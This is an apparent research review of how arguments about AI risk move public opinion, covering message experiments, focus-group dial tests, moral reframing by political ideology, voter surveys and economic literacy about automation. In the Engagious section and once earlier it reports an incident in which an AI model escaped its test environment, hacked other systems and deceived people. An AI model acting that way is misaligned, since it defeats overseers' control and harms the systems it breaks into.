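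The talk that Kestin and Soares studied also included counterarguments but had a different result. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Afterwards, 29 people raised their estimates of existential risk, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

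One explanation is that Soares could answer the objections, while AI Impacts listed them without replies. People who chose to attend the talk may also have been easier to persuade. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing randomly assigned groups an argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

Newcomers' estimates rose the most at the talk, by an average of 12 points, compared with 10 points among people who had heard a moderate amount about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. The three groups started with similar estimates, so the better-informed people had about as much room to rise as the newcomers. But Slate Star Codex found only a small difference, with a rise of 0.8 points among people with little familiarity with AI risk and 0.5 overall.

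### Do warnings about everyday harms work better?

An American experiment from May 2024 shows that such warnings can change opinions. About 880 people read a mock news article about AI's dangers for jobs, health care, public safety, education and daily life. Another 830 read one about its benefits in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The table shows how each article changed average answers on seven-point scales.

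| Question | Article on risks | Article on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a good effect on jobs, health care and other areas? | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | +0.21 | No significant change |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | +0.31 | No significant change |

The effect of 0.80 points is large, but the question covered the same subjects as the article, so people may partly have repeated what they had just read. The effect on support for regulation was about a quarter as large. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so the remaining people in the article groups may have been more attentive than those in the control group. Because the risk article combined several dangers,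 the experiment can't show how much of the article's effect came from the danger to jobs.

These results also aren't directly comparable with those from the studies of extinction warnings, which used different questions, audiences and lengths of text. Length alone could matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment, support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a single sentence saying that AI would disrupt lives and could end humanity, and 58% among people who didn't read it. The effect may have been small because the message was short, not because it mentioned extinction.

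Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made a closer comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophe, present-day harms or benefits. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, people were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about a threat to humanity, even after dramatic warnings. This supports Seismic's view of what worries people most, but it doesn't show which headlines changed their level of concern more.

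A direct test would randomly assign people to equally long messages about extinction, jobs or children, or to no message, and then ask everyone the same questions about policy. It would also need several messages on each theme. To measure the difference between two themes to within 3 percentage points, researchers would need about 2,100 people per theme. Splitting a sample the size of Seismic's into four equal groups would raise that margin of error to nearly 9 points.

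### Which objections does an argument need to answer?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people why they agreed or disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which mentions AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. The table gives the share who mentioned each objection, with a suggestion of what an argument would need to explain in response. Some people mentioned more than one objection.

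| Objection | Share | What an argument would need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Why AI needs attention as well |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | How it could happen |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Why preparation has to start early |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Why control could fail |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Why safety measures needn't sacrifice them |
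| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Why a system without feelings or awareness could be dangerous |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | What evidence exists outside fiction |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | How software can affect the physical world |

Many people who thought other problems mattered more were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. A campaigner might avoid that objection by leaving out the comparison, though the comparison makes clear that the danger is on a larger scale than job losses. People also often mentioned climate change. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and wants to confirm it in a larger sample.

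Some people rejected warnings of extinction but still wanted companies or governments to monitor AI carefully. A warning about serious misuse might be more believable to them. This fits AI Impacts' finding that arguments about human failures did better than arguments about hostile machines. A campaigner who believes extinction is possible can begin with misuse without denying the risk of extinction.

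Several objections rest on factual mistakes, such as the belief that AI can only do what it was programmed to do. Correcting these mistakes might help, but Rethink Priorities hasn't tested this. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so someone who accepts the correction may find another reason to disagree. Nobody in the published examples said the subject was too frightening to think about, though people who avoid thoughts of death might not notice they are doing so.

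These answers also come from an online sample with an average age of about 34, and they were collected when AI was far less capable. One person doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Fewer people may now think that AI is too weak to be dangerous. Campaigners can also point to real events. Engagious (2026), for example, describes an AI model's escape from a test environment before turning to future catastrophes.

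## Which arguments work with conservatives and which with liberals?

Conservatives and liberals seem to respond to many of the same arguments about AI, including those about lost jobs, harm to children and things AI systems have already done. The clearest differences are that conservatives are less impressed by warnings from technology executives, more wary of regulation in the abstract and more worried about China. Most of the evidence comes from focus groups and polls. Experiments on other political issues have tested moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, but very little research has tested whether it works for AI.

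### The Engagious dial tests

In summer 2026, Engagious tested scripted messages about AI risk on four groups: conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It held the first round on 28 and 29 July, rewrote the script, and held the second on 13 and 20 August. The researchers expected a message to do best if it first gained credibility by discussing problems people already worried about, then introduced catastrophic risks, and then called for regulation.

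The script they ended up recommending follows this order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
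4. Specific government measures to reduce these dangers.

In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the incident, and it says this account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

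The incident may well have made the later groups more receptive, but there was no control group, and Engagious also changed the script in other ways. The first version claimed that AI was making people "dumber", which didn't persuade people who used AI and felt no dumber themselves. The second version instead called AI "dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals. The second version also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have had the same effect. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

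It's also unclear why the executives' warnings failed with conservatives. Perhaps conservatives distrusted these three men in particular, or perhaps they wanted stronger evidence than anyone's opinion. An experiment could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to get the same script with a warning from an executive, a warning from someone conservatives admire, or the incident.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed regulation. Participants doubted its claims that AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy, and didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. A script written by the AI industry might have been more convincing.

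### Specific safeguards or "more regulation"?

Engagious asked participants about six measures:

- safety tests by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- an off switch for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. A speaker might therefore need to reassure conservatives that a rule has a limited purpose, and to explain who will enforce it when talking to liberals.

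First-round participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaigner who mainly wants an off switch or safety tests may not have to convince people first that AI could cause extinction.

A larger survey also suggests that people prefer specific rules. The Institute for Family Studies questioned almost 6,200 Americans for a report published in January 2026. Nationally, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, while 62% thought state governments should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and homes. But the first question mentions children, which probably raised support whatever people thought of regulation. A fairer test would describe the same rule to everyone but call it "regulation" for only half.

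### Arguing from the listener's own values

Moral reframing means appealing to values the listener already holds to defend a position they would normally oppose. It draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals put most weight on care and fairness. Conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity, so the usual advice is to build arguments for conservatives on those three.

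*Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews a decade of studies on issues other than AI. In one, conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading that pollution is dirty and disgusting than after reading about the damage it does. In another, liberals supported military spending more when told that the armed forces help to overcome inequality and discrimination. Such arguments may work because they make the position seem to fit the listener's values. Listeners may also think the speaker is on their side, which suggests that the method would fail if they already disliked the speaker. For example, Feinberg and Willer doubt that liberals would accept an argument about fairness from Donald Trump.

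Feinberg and Willer ran several of these studies themselves, and they acknowledge that other studies have had inconsistent results. One example is *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, in which Voelkel and Feinberg tested arguments against the 2016 presidential candidates. In their second study, the predicted difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant on two of the three measures and only marginally significant on the third.

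In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) suspected that the usual advice was wrong about conservatives, who value care and fairness as well as loyalty, authority and purity. They asked Americans to rate nine positions, such as support for universal healthcare and opposition to pornography, on a scale from −100 to 100, and to rate them again a week later. Just before the second rating, a random third read arguments based on care and fairness, another third read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and the rest read none. On healthcare, for example, the first group read that everyone should have access to doctors, and the second read that treating the uninsured would rid America of infectious diseases and keep it strong.

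The table shows how far each type of argument moved opinion towards the positions, compared with no argument. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

| | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +8.9 | −2.2 |
| Conservatives | +9.2 | +8.0 |

Arguments based on care and fairness worked about equally well on liberals and conservatives, while arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity worked only on conservatives. The latter moved conservatives about 10 points more than liberals on a 200-point scale, but the margin of error is almost as large. The experiment included only 375 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk in 2018, and a few sentences of argument produced small changes. The result needs repeating, but it suggests that someone addressing a mixed audience should talk about preventing harm and treating people fairly.

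Research on climate change supports the same conclusion. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Matching a climate message to a person's top value modestly increased concern and support for policies, but messages matched to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who assumes that every conservative wants to hear about purity or patriotism could therefore do worse than one who doesn't tailor the message.

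### Has anyone tested moral reframing on AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested moral reframing on AI risk. In the closest test, Castelo and Ward found that arguments for AI in healthcare did about equally well with conservatives whether they were based on conservative values or on fairness, and concluded that reframing may not work on conservatives.

Jansson and Strimling's results suggest another explanation. If conservatives respond to both types of argument, Castelo and Ward's two texts may have persuaded them equally well. Castelo and Ward had no group that read neither text, so they couldn't tell whether both arguments had worked or neither had. The liberals in their study preferred the fairness argument to the purity one, which is also consistent with Jansson and Strimling's results.

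Other experiments tested moral arguments against AI without matching them to people's politics. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) gave Americans texts opposing hiring algorithms or crime-detection technology. Some texts made moral arguments about harm, bias or lost freedom, and others made practical arguments about expense and inefficiency. Both kinds made people more opposed to the technology than a neutral description did.

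The moral texts also made people more likely to see their view as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical texts made them less likely to. In the last of the three experiments, which had 1,015 participants, the moral text made people less willing to compromise as well. Moral texts might suit a movement that needs committed activists, since people with moral convictions tend to be more politically active, but they could be a problem for someone trying to get both parties to agree on an AI bill.

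Many opponents of AI may already see the issue in moral terms. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that most opponents of AI said they would oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial. People can't easily predict how they would react to such proof, but the answers suggest that many objections to AI go beyond its practical risks.

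Appeals to values may also matter more for some AI risks than for others. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen and why. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. An appeal to family or country would do little to settle that disagreement.

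The guests' disagreements about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. The chatbot entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda pointed to evidence that companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this evidence but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a person. Podcast guests know far more about AI than most voters, so the public may disagree for other reasons. Still, these findings fit the Engagious sessions, where conservatives mainly doubted that a catastrophe was plausible, and an account of a real event seemed to help.

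### A national conservative case against superintelligence

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who describes himself as a conservative, used moral reframing in a speech at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The audience included Trump administration staff and religious leaders. Miller called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "a false god" and argued that it would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

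Miller began with extinction but moved on quickly, because he had found that many people thought the danger was too speculative or distant. Most of the talk was about what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that built them. He also said AI would take every job, leaving families dependent on government payments and husbands unable to provide for them, and that young people would prefer artificial partners to marriage. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs without ever assimilating, and accused their developers of building a substitute for God.

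These arguments give conservatives reasons to oppose superintelligence even if they don't think the probability of extinction is high. Some could put off other listeners. The comparison with immigration, for instance, would probably offend many liberals, and Jansson and Strimling's results suggest that appeals to tradition or religious purity wouldn't move them.

Miller thought the talk went well and mentioned good questions and interest from conservative media. That doesn't show the talk changed anyone's mind. The people who asked questions may have already agreed with him, and the audience of committed national conservatives was unlike the wider Republican electorate.

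Other advocates may not want to speak this way. Miller says most AI safety campaigners lean left. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied 249 American liberals and found that opposition to using moral reframing came from concerns about integrity. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes experiments in which liberals were less willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it appealed to conservative values. The moral language of a message about border control made little difference to conservatives. It may therefore be easier to find conservatives who will make a conservative case about AI than to persuade liberals to make it.

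### Religion, family and work

The Institute for Family Studies tested some of these themes by showing voters five quotations about AI in random order, without naming their sources. Two, from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, were critical or cautious. The other three came from Altman, who runs OpenAI; Marc Andreessen, an investor; and David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI.

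| Source of the quotation | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment and systems that respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
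| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Andreessen's statement divided voters almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing, while only 18% disagreed with Altman's. Voters seem more receptive to praise for AI when it is about scientific progress than when it presents AI as a moral duty.

These figures combine voters of all parties, so they don't show which quotations appealed most to conservatives. The quotations also differ in strength. Even someone who likes AI and wants no new laws could easily agree with the pope that developers should think about right and wrong. Hawley's quotation is much harsher, which makes its 44% more striking.

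The success of the pope's quotation isn't clear evidence that religious arguments work, either. It mentions justice, solidarity and "reverence for life", but not God, and voters didn't know it came from a pope. Miller's claim that superintelligence is a false god is much more overtly religious. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 46% of Americans disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and almost half disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits. That makes the claim a risky opening for a general audience, though devout listeners may well react differently.

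Arguments about children have a broader appeal. In the Institute for Family Studies' survey, 63% of voters opposed AI friends or companions for children, and both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. But voters were almost as concerned about large-scale harm when the institute described it concretely. It asked whether companies should face major financial penalties in five situations:

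| What the AI system did | Voters who supported penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect help with studying | 43% |

Support tended to be higher in the mostly Republican states the institute studied than the national average, particularly for the suicide, terrorism and power plant cases. So conservatives seem to be concerned about more than families. But people were judging who should pay after a disaster, and someone can support a penalty for a rogue AI system without expecting such a system to exist.

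Both parties also care about work, but the wording probably matters. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that most Democrats and most Republicans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, but the parties were far apart on inequality. A speaker addressing conservatives might therefore do better to talk about people losing their jobs, and the pride and independence that work brings, than about the gap between rich and poor. Hawley's quotation combines the dignity of workers with an attack on the rich, so we can't tell from it which part people liked. Nobody seems to have tested the two arguments separately on conservatives and liberals.

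### National security can support caution or speed

Conservatives in the Engagious sessions worried more than liberals did about China and other countries getting control of AI chips and using them against the United States. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did relatively well with Trump voters in the Seismic Foundation's test. Security therefore looks like a promising argument to use with conservatives for export controls and tests of dangerous AI models.

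The same concern can make people oppose limits on American companies. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities in every group, but Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to favour speed. Some conservative men in the Engagious sessions feared that American rules would not restrain China.

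Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which would answer their objection by restraining China too. Miller answered it differently at his conference, arguing that the two countries were racing off a cliff because neither could control a superintelligence, so even the winner would lose. That argument only works on people who already believe that control would fail.

Arguments about AI risk may work with conservatives without mentioning China. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI and the protection of workers as very or extremely important, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with countries such as China. A speaker could start with human control and jobs, then add competition for Republicans or environmental damage for Democrats, who gave it more weight.

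### Would voters reward a candidate for taking a position on AI?

The Institute for Family Studies also tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects how people say they would vote. It told each person about a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. It chose both the party and the policy at random. People then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

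Liability for harm to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Democratic-leaning voters opposed candidates who supported the other two policies, while Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about them. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, both Democratic- and Republican-leaning voters reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws.

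The institute assigned the policies at random, so it can attribute the average differences in people's answers to the policies. But how people say they would vote is a poor guide to how they would actually vote. A loyal Republican might say that a policy makes them "less likely" to support a candidate and still vote for that candidate because the alternative is a Democrat. In an election, voters also weigh AI against prices, immigration and other issues.

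The comparison between states is weaker still, because the institute couldn't assign people to states at random. Republicans in strongly Republican states may differ from those elsewhere in age, religion or education. There were also six combinations of party and policy, so dividing people further by state and political leaning leaves small groups. If half the sample lived in the most Republican states and half of those people leaned Republican, only about 260 of them would have heard about any one combination.

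The institute itself has repeatedly warned against federal preemption of state AI laws. It says it worded the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But protecting children is an easy policy to like, and a candidate who simply wants to limit state laws has no such appealing purpose. Opponents of state laws would probably mention the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules, and including that argument might have made the position more popular.

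The institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls policies to accelerate AI "a political loser for Republicans". The full report is more cautious and advises readers to take the reported changes in voting "with a grain of salt". It also says that Republican voters in strongly Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws.

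## Does economic literacy change how people respond to arguments about AI?

Nobody has yet shown that people who understand economics respond differently to arguments about AI risk. A trial registered in June 2026 could provide part of the answer, but it has no public results. Related experiments, mostly about automation and jobs, suggest that economic information can change people's expectations about employment but has much less effect on which policies they support. Understanding economics is also little help in judging whether people could lose control of AI.

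### Literacy, education, income and ideology

Economic literacy is an understanding of basic economic reasoning, such as when machines replace workers and when they increase demand for workers. It's easy to confuse with education, wealth or support for free markets. Someone can have a doctorate in chemistry and not know why a tariff raises prices. A rich person may like AI because they own shares in technology companies, whatever they know about economics. Someone who wants the government to leave markets alone may dismiss fears about jobs even if they can't explain where new jobs would come from.

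An Italian experiment on price controls for olive oil shows that economic literacy and education can have different effects. Magistro (2022), in *Party cues or policy information?*, measured literacy with questions about financial concepts, such as inflation and compound interest, and about the effects of economic policies. She then gave people a statement about price controls from their party's leader, an exercise on the controls' costs and benefits, or neither.

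The exercise made economically literate people 21% less likely to support price controls and had no significant effect on less literate people. The leader's statement made less literate people 5% more likely to support the controls and had no significant effect on literate people. Education was only weakly correlated with economic literacy, and more and less educated people didn't differ in how they responded.

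The effect of the leader's statement was small, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The exercise result is more convincing because the effect on economically literate people was large. If the same pattern held for AI, economically literate people would respond more to evidence about what a law would do, and others would respond more to their party's position on it.

Ideology is harder to separate from literacy. A typical test question is what happens to prices when a country restricts imports. The correct answer is that they rise, but some people who favour free trade may choose it because of their politics. In an earlier sample of 1,100 Italians, Magistro found that economically literate people were more likely to favour free trade, immigration and the euro. Understanding economics may lead people to these views, or holding these views may make the test easier.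 A fairer test would also include questions whose correct answers suit the left, such as why factory owners might ignore the harm their pollution does to neighbours.

### Will AI replace clerks or create work for them?

Suppose a bookkeeping firm employs 10 clerks. An AI system lets each clerk do twice as much work, and competition forces the firm to halve its price. Whether the firm then needs more or fewer clerks depends on how much more bookkeeping customers buy at the lower price.

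The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly demand responds to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the amount of work customers want by 2^*e*. Each clerk does twice as much as before, so a firm that had 10 clerks now needs 10 × 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 10 × 2^(*e*−1).

| Elasticity (*e*) | Work that customers want | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | about 7 |
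| 1 | twice as much | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | about 14 |

When *e* is below 1, the AI system substitutes for clerks, because the firm needs fewer of them. When *e* is above 1, it complements them, because customers want so much more bookkeeping that the firm has to hire more clerks. Someone who understands this could therefore expect AI to destroy jobs in one industry and create them in another.

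It also shows that people aren't mistaken to expect AI to increase economic growth but not jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 American adults that found this expectation. With an elasticity of 0.5, the bookkeeping firm does 41% more work with 29% fewer clerks. The displaced clerks may find jobs elsewhere, since customers can spend what they save on other things, but those jobs may be worse or slow to appear.

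The price may not fall either. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues point out in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* that a firm with little competition can automate without lowering its price. Demand then stays the same, and the bookkeeping firm needs only five clerks. Someone who believes the economy is rigged may understand the theory and still expect this outcome.

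The optimistic argument depends on people doing the extra work. If AI can do it too, higher demand for bookkeeping doesn't mean higher demand for clerks. Suppose *e* is 1.5 and the AI system learns to do nine-tenths of the work without human help. At the same price, the firm would need one or two clerks instead of 14. The clerks could move to other occupations, but AI that could do most jobs cheaply would compete with them there too. So a person who knows that earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed still has to ask whether the next AI systems will leave people enough work.

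This reasoning does not address the risk of losing control of AI. The clerk example assumes that the AI system does the bookkeeping its owners ask for. Whether a much more capable system would follow instructions, or let people switch it off, depends on how developers build and train it, not on the elasticity of demand. Someone who expects the firm to hire four more clerks can therefore still think AI might cause human extinction.

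### A trial that teaches people economics

The most direct test of economic literacy and attitudes to AI is a trial by two researchers at Cornell University. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos, chosen at random:

- **Substitute:** how technology can replace human labour and reduce demand for it in some tasks
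- **Complement:** how technology can make workers more productive and raise their wages
- **Control:** the Coase theorem, which holds that people can bargain their way to an efficient solution when one harms another, if bargaining costs nothing

The trial has a 3 × 2 × 2 design that combines the three videos with two other random assignments. Half of the participants see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. Near the end, half read that economists think AI may increase the returns to owning things such as shares, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these. They read this just before the questions on inequality and taxes on capital, so it can't affect their earlier answers.

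Bottan and Preuss planned to measure what people expect for the labour market, incomes and themselves, as well as their views on redistribution and AI regulation. They also planned to offer people a chance to improve their skills and record who accepted. Random assignment separates the effect of the lesson from those of education, income and ideology.

The trial was scheduled for 16 to 27 June 2026, but the registry lists no results or papers. The trial therefore provides no evidence yet on the effect of economic literacy.

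The trial tests whether a short lesson changes people's views. Even good results would not show whether people who already understand economics respond differently to a warning, which a campaigner may want to know. Researchers could find out by measuring participants' economic literacy first and then showing a random half of them an argument about AI risk.

The control video, which covers the Coase theorem, might itself reduce support for AI rules, because the theorem is often used to argue that some problems don't need regulation. If it did, the other two videos would seem to increase support even if they had no effect. Comparing the substitute and complement videos with each other avoids this problem, but each covers only half of the theory, and someone fully literate in economics would know both halves.

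### Beliefs about jobs and the policies that go with them

People already have theories about how AI affects the economy, and these are related to what they want from the government. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 about AI's effects on workers, consumers and firms. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. For example, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect lower wages, the method may group them together.

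Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four groups they found:

- **Complementers** think AI will enhance what workers can do.
- **Substituters** think it will replace them.
- **Skeptics** doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- **Uncertains** don't know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, Complementers preferred retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Magistro links only these two groups to particular policies, possibly because the other two have less definite views about what will happen.

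The groups aren't a measure of how well people understand economics. A Substituter may have thought carefully about an industry where lower prices bring few extra customers, while a Complementer may simply like new technology. The survey also can't show that beliefs about AI caused the policy preferences, since someone who already wanted less immigration could have come to see AI as another threat to workers.

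The groups' politics have probably changed too. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) found that Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers and were more likely to be Republicans, while Complementers leaned towards the Democrats. Since then, Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months, which should show whether the groups' party leanings have changed and whether their views on policy have changed with them.

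*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect AI to replace workers, and they wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for important differences in the make-up of the two groups. Politicians were more sceptical of AI's benefits in places where earlier automation had been widespread, so what they had seen locally may have mattered as much as what they knew about economics.

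### Does information about jobs and prices change minds?

In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg tested whether evidence from economic research could reduce fears about automation (*The End of Work Feels Near*, 2024). They surveyed 5,147 Americans and Germans aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment.

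One randomly selected group read that digital technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of 17 countries, according to which robots had not reduced total hours worked. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people. A control group read neither text.

The reassuring text reduced concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect about as large as the difference in concern between Americans who trust the government and those who don't. The text about skills had little effect, probably because about 90% of people already expected automation to affect some workers more than others.

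The reassuring text had no significant average effect on support for policies such as redistribution, help for the poor and job training. But the effect varied with people's prior beliefs, which Arntz and colleagues had measured by asking whether technology would raise or lower the value of human work.

| Prior belief about the value of human work | Concern about unemployment | Support for government help |
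|---|---|---|
| It will rise | No change | Fell |
| It will stay about the same | Fell | Rose somewhat |
| It will fall | Fell | No change |

The pessimists in the bottom row accepted the evidence about unemployment but wanted the same policies as before. Arntz and colleagues suggest that good news can lower support for such policies by making help seem less necessary, but can also raise it by making the problem seem small enough for the government to solve. The study had too few participants to compare the groups precisely, so the pattern needs to be replicated, especially the small rise in the middle row.

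The experiment tested reassurance, so it can't show how people with different beliefs would respond to a warning. Its evidence was about industrial robots and dated from years before ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects of newer AI remain largely unknown. They contacted the American participants again four weeks later but couldn't tell whether the experiment's effects had lasted, possibly because the control group had since come across similar information.

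Bottan and Preuss could easily miss an effect of this size. With 500 people watching each video, they would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the viewers of two videos.

Automation can also seem fairer to people who are told about both its harms and its benefits. Magistro and colleagues had about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States judge a firm's decision to automate. One group read a news article that described only lost jobs and lower wages. Another read that some people would gain jobs, others would lose them and prices might fall. A third saw tables with exact, randomly varied figures for jobs, wages and prices.

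The average fairness rating was 3.23 among people who read only about the costs. The vague account of costs and benefits raised it by 0.45 points, and the exact figures raised it by 0.14. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people imagined larger benefits when they had no numbers. If so, a vague promise that AI will "create jobs as well as destroying them" may reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

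Falling prices had the largest effect on whether people thought automation was fair. They were much more likely to think so when the product became 20% or 50% cheaper than when its price stayed the same. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found something similar in a conjoint experiment on generative AI and offshoring. The 6,000 American and Canadian participants were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. People who warn about AI's effect on employment rarely mention prices, so an opponent who does may have a persuasive reply.

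But neither the vague account nor the figures changed support for any of eight policies, including a basic income, trade barriers and a tax on firms that replace workers with machines. People in all the groups liked retraining best. Arntz and colleagues also found that people could change their minds about the economy while their views on what the government should do stayed the same on average.

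The experiment comes close to testing economic literacy. After seeing the first table, people were asked how much cheaper the product had become and how many workers the firm employed before and after automating. Those who answered both questions correctly responded more to changes in prices and in the number of highly skilled jobs than those who got both wrong. That fits the idea that economically literate people pay more attention to trade-offs. But the questions required only reading a table and doing simple arithmetic, so they may have measured attention instead, as the researchers acknowledge. People who said they knew more about automation showed a similar pattern, but they may have been more confident rather than more knowledgeable.

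### Knowing about AI and using it

Knowledge of technology may make warnings about jobs more effective. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work that requires thinking, and compared them with a placebo group. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, particularly among people whose type of job it described. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, as predicted.

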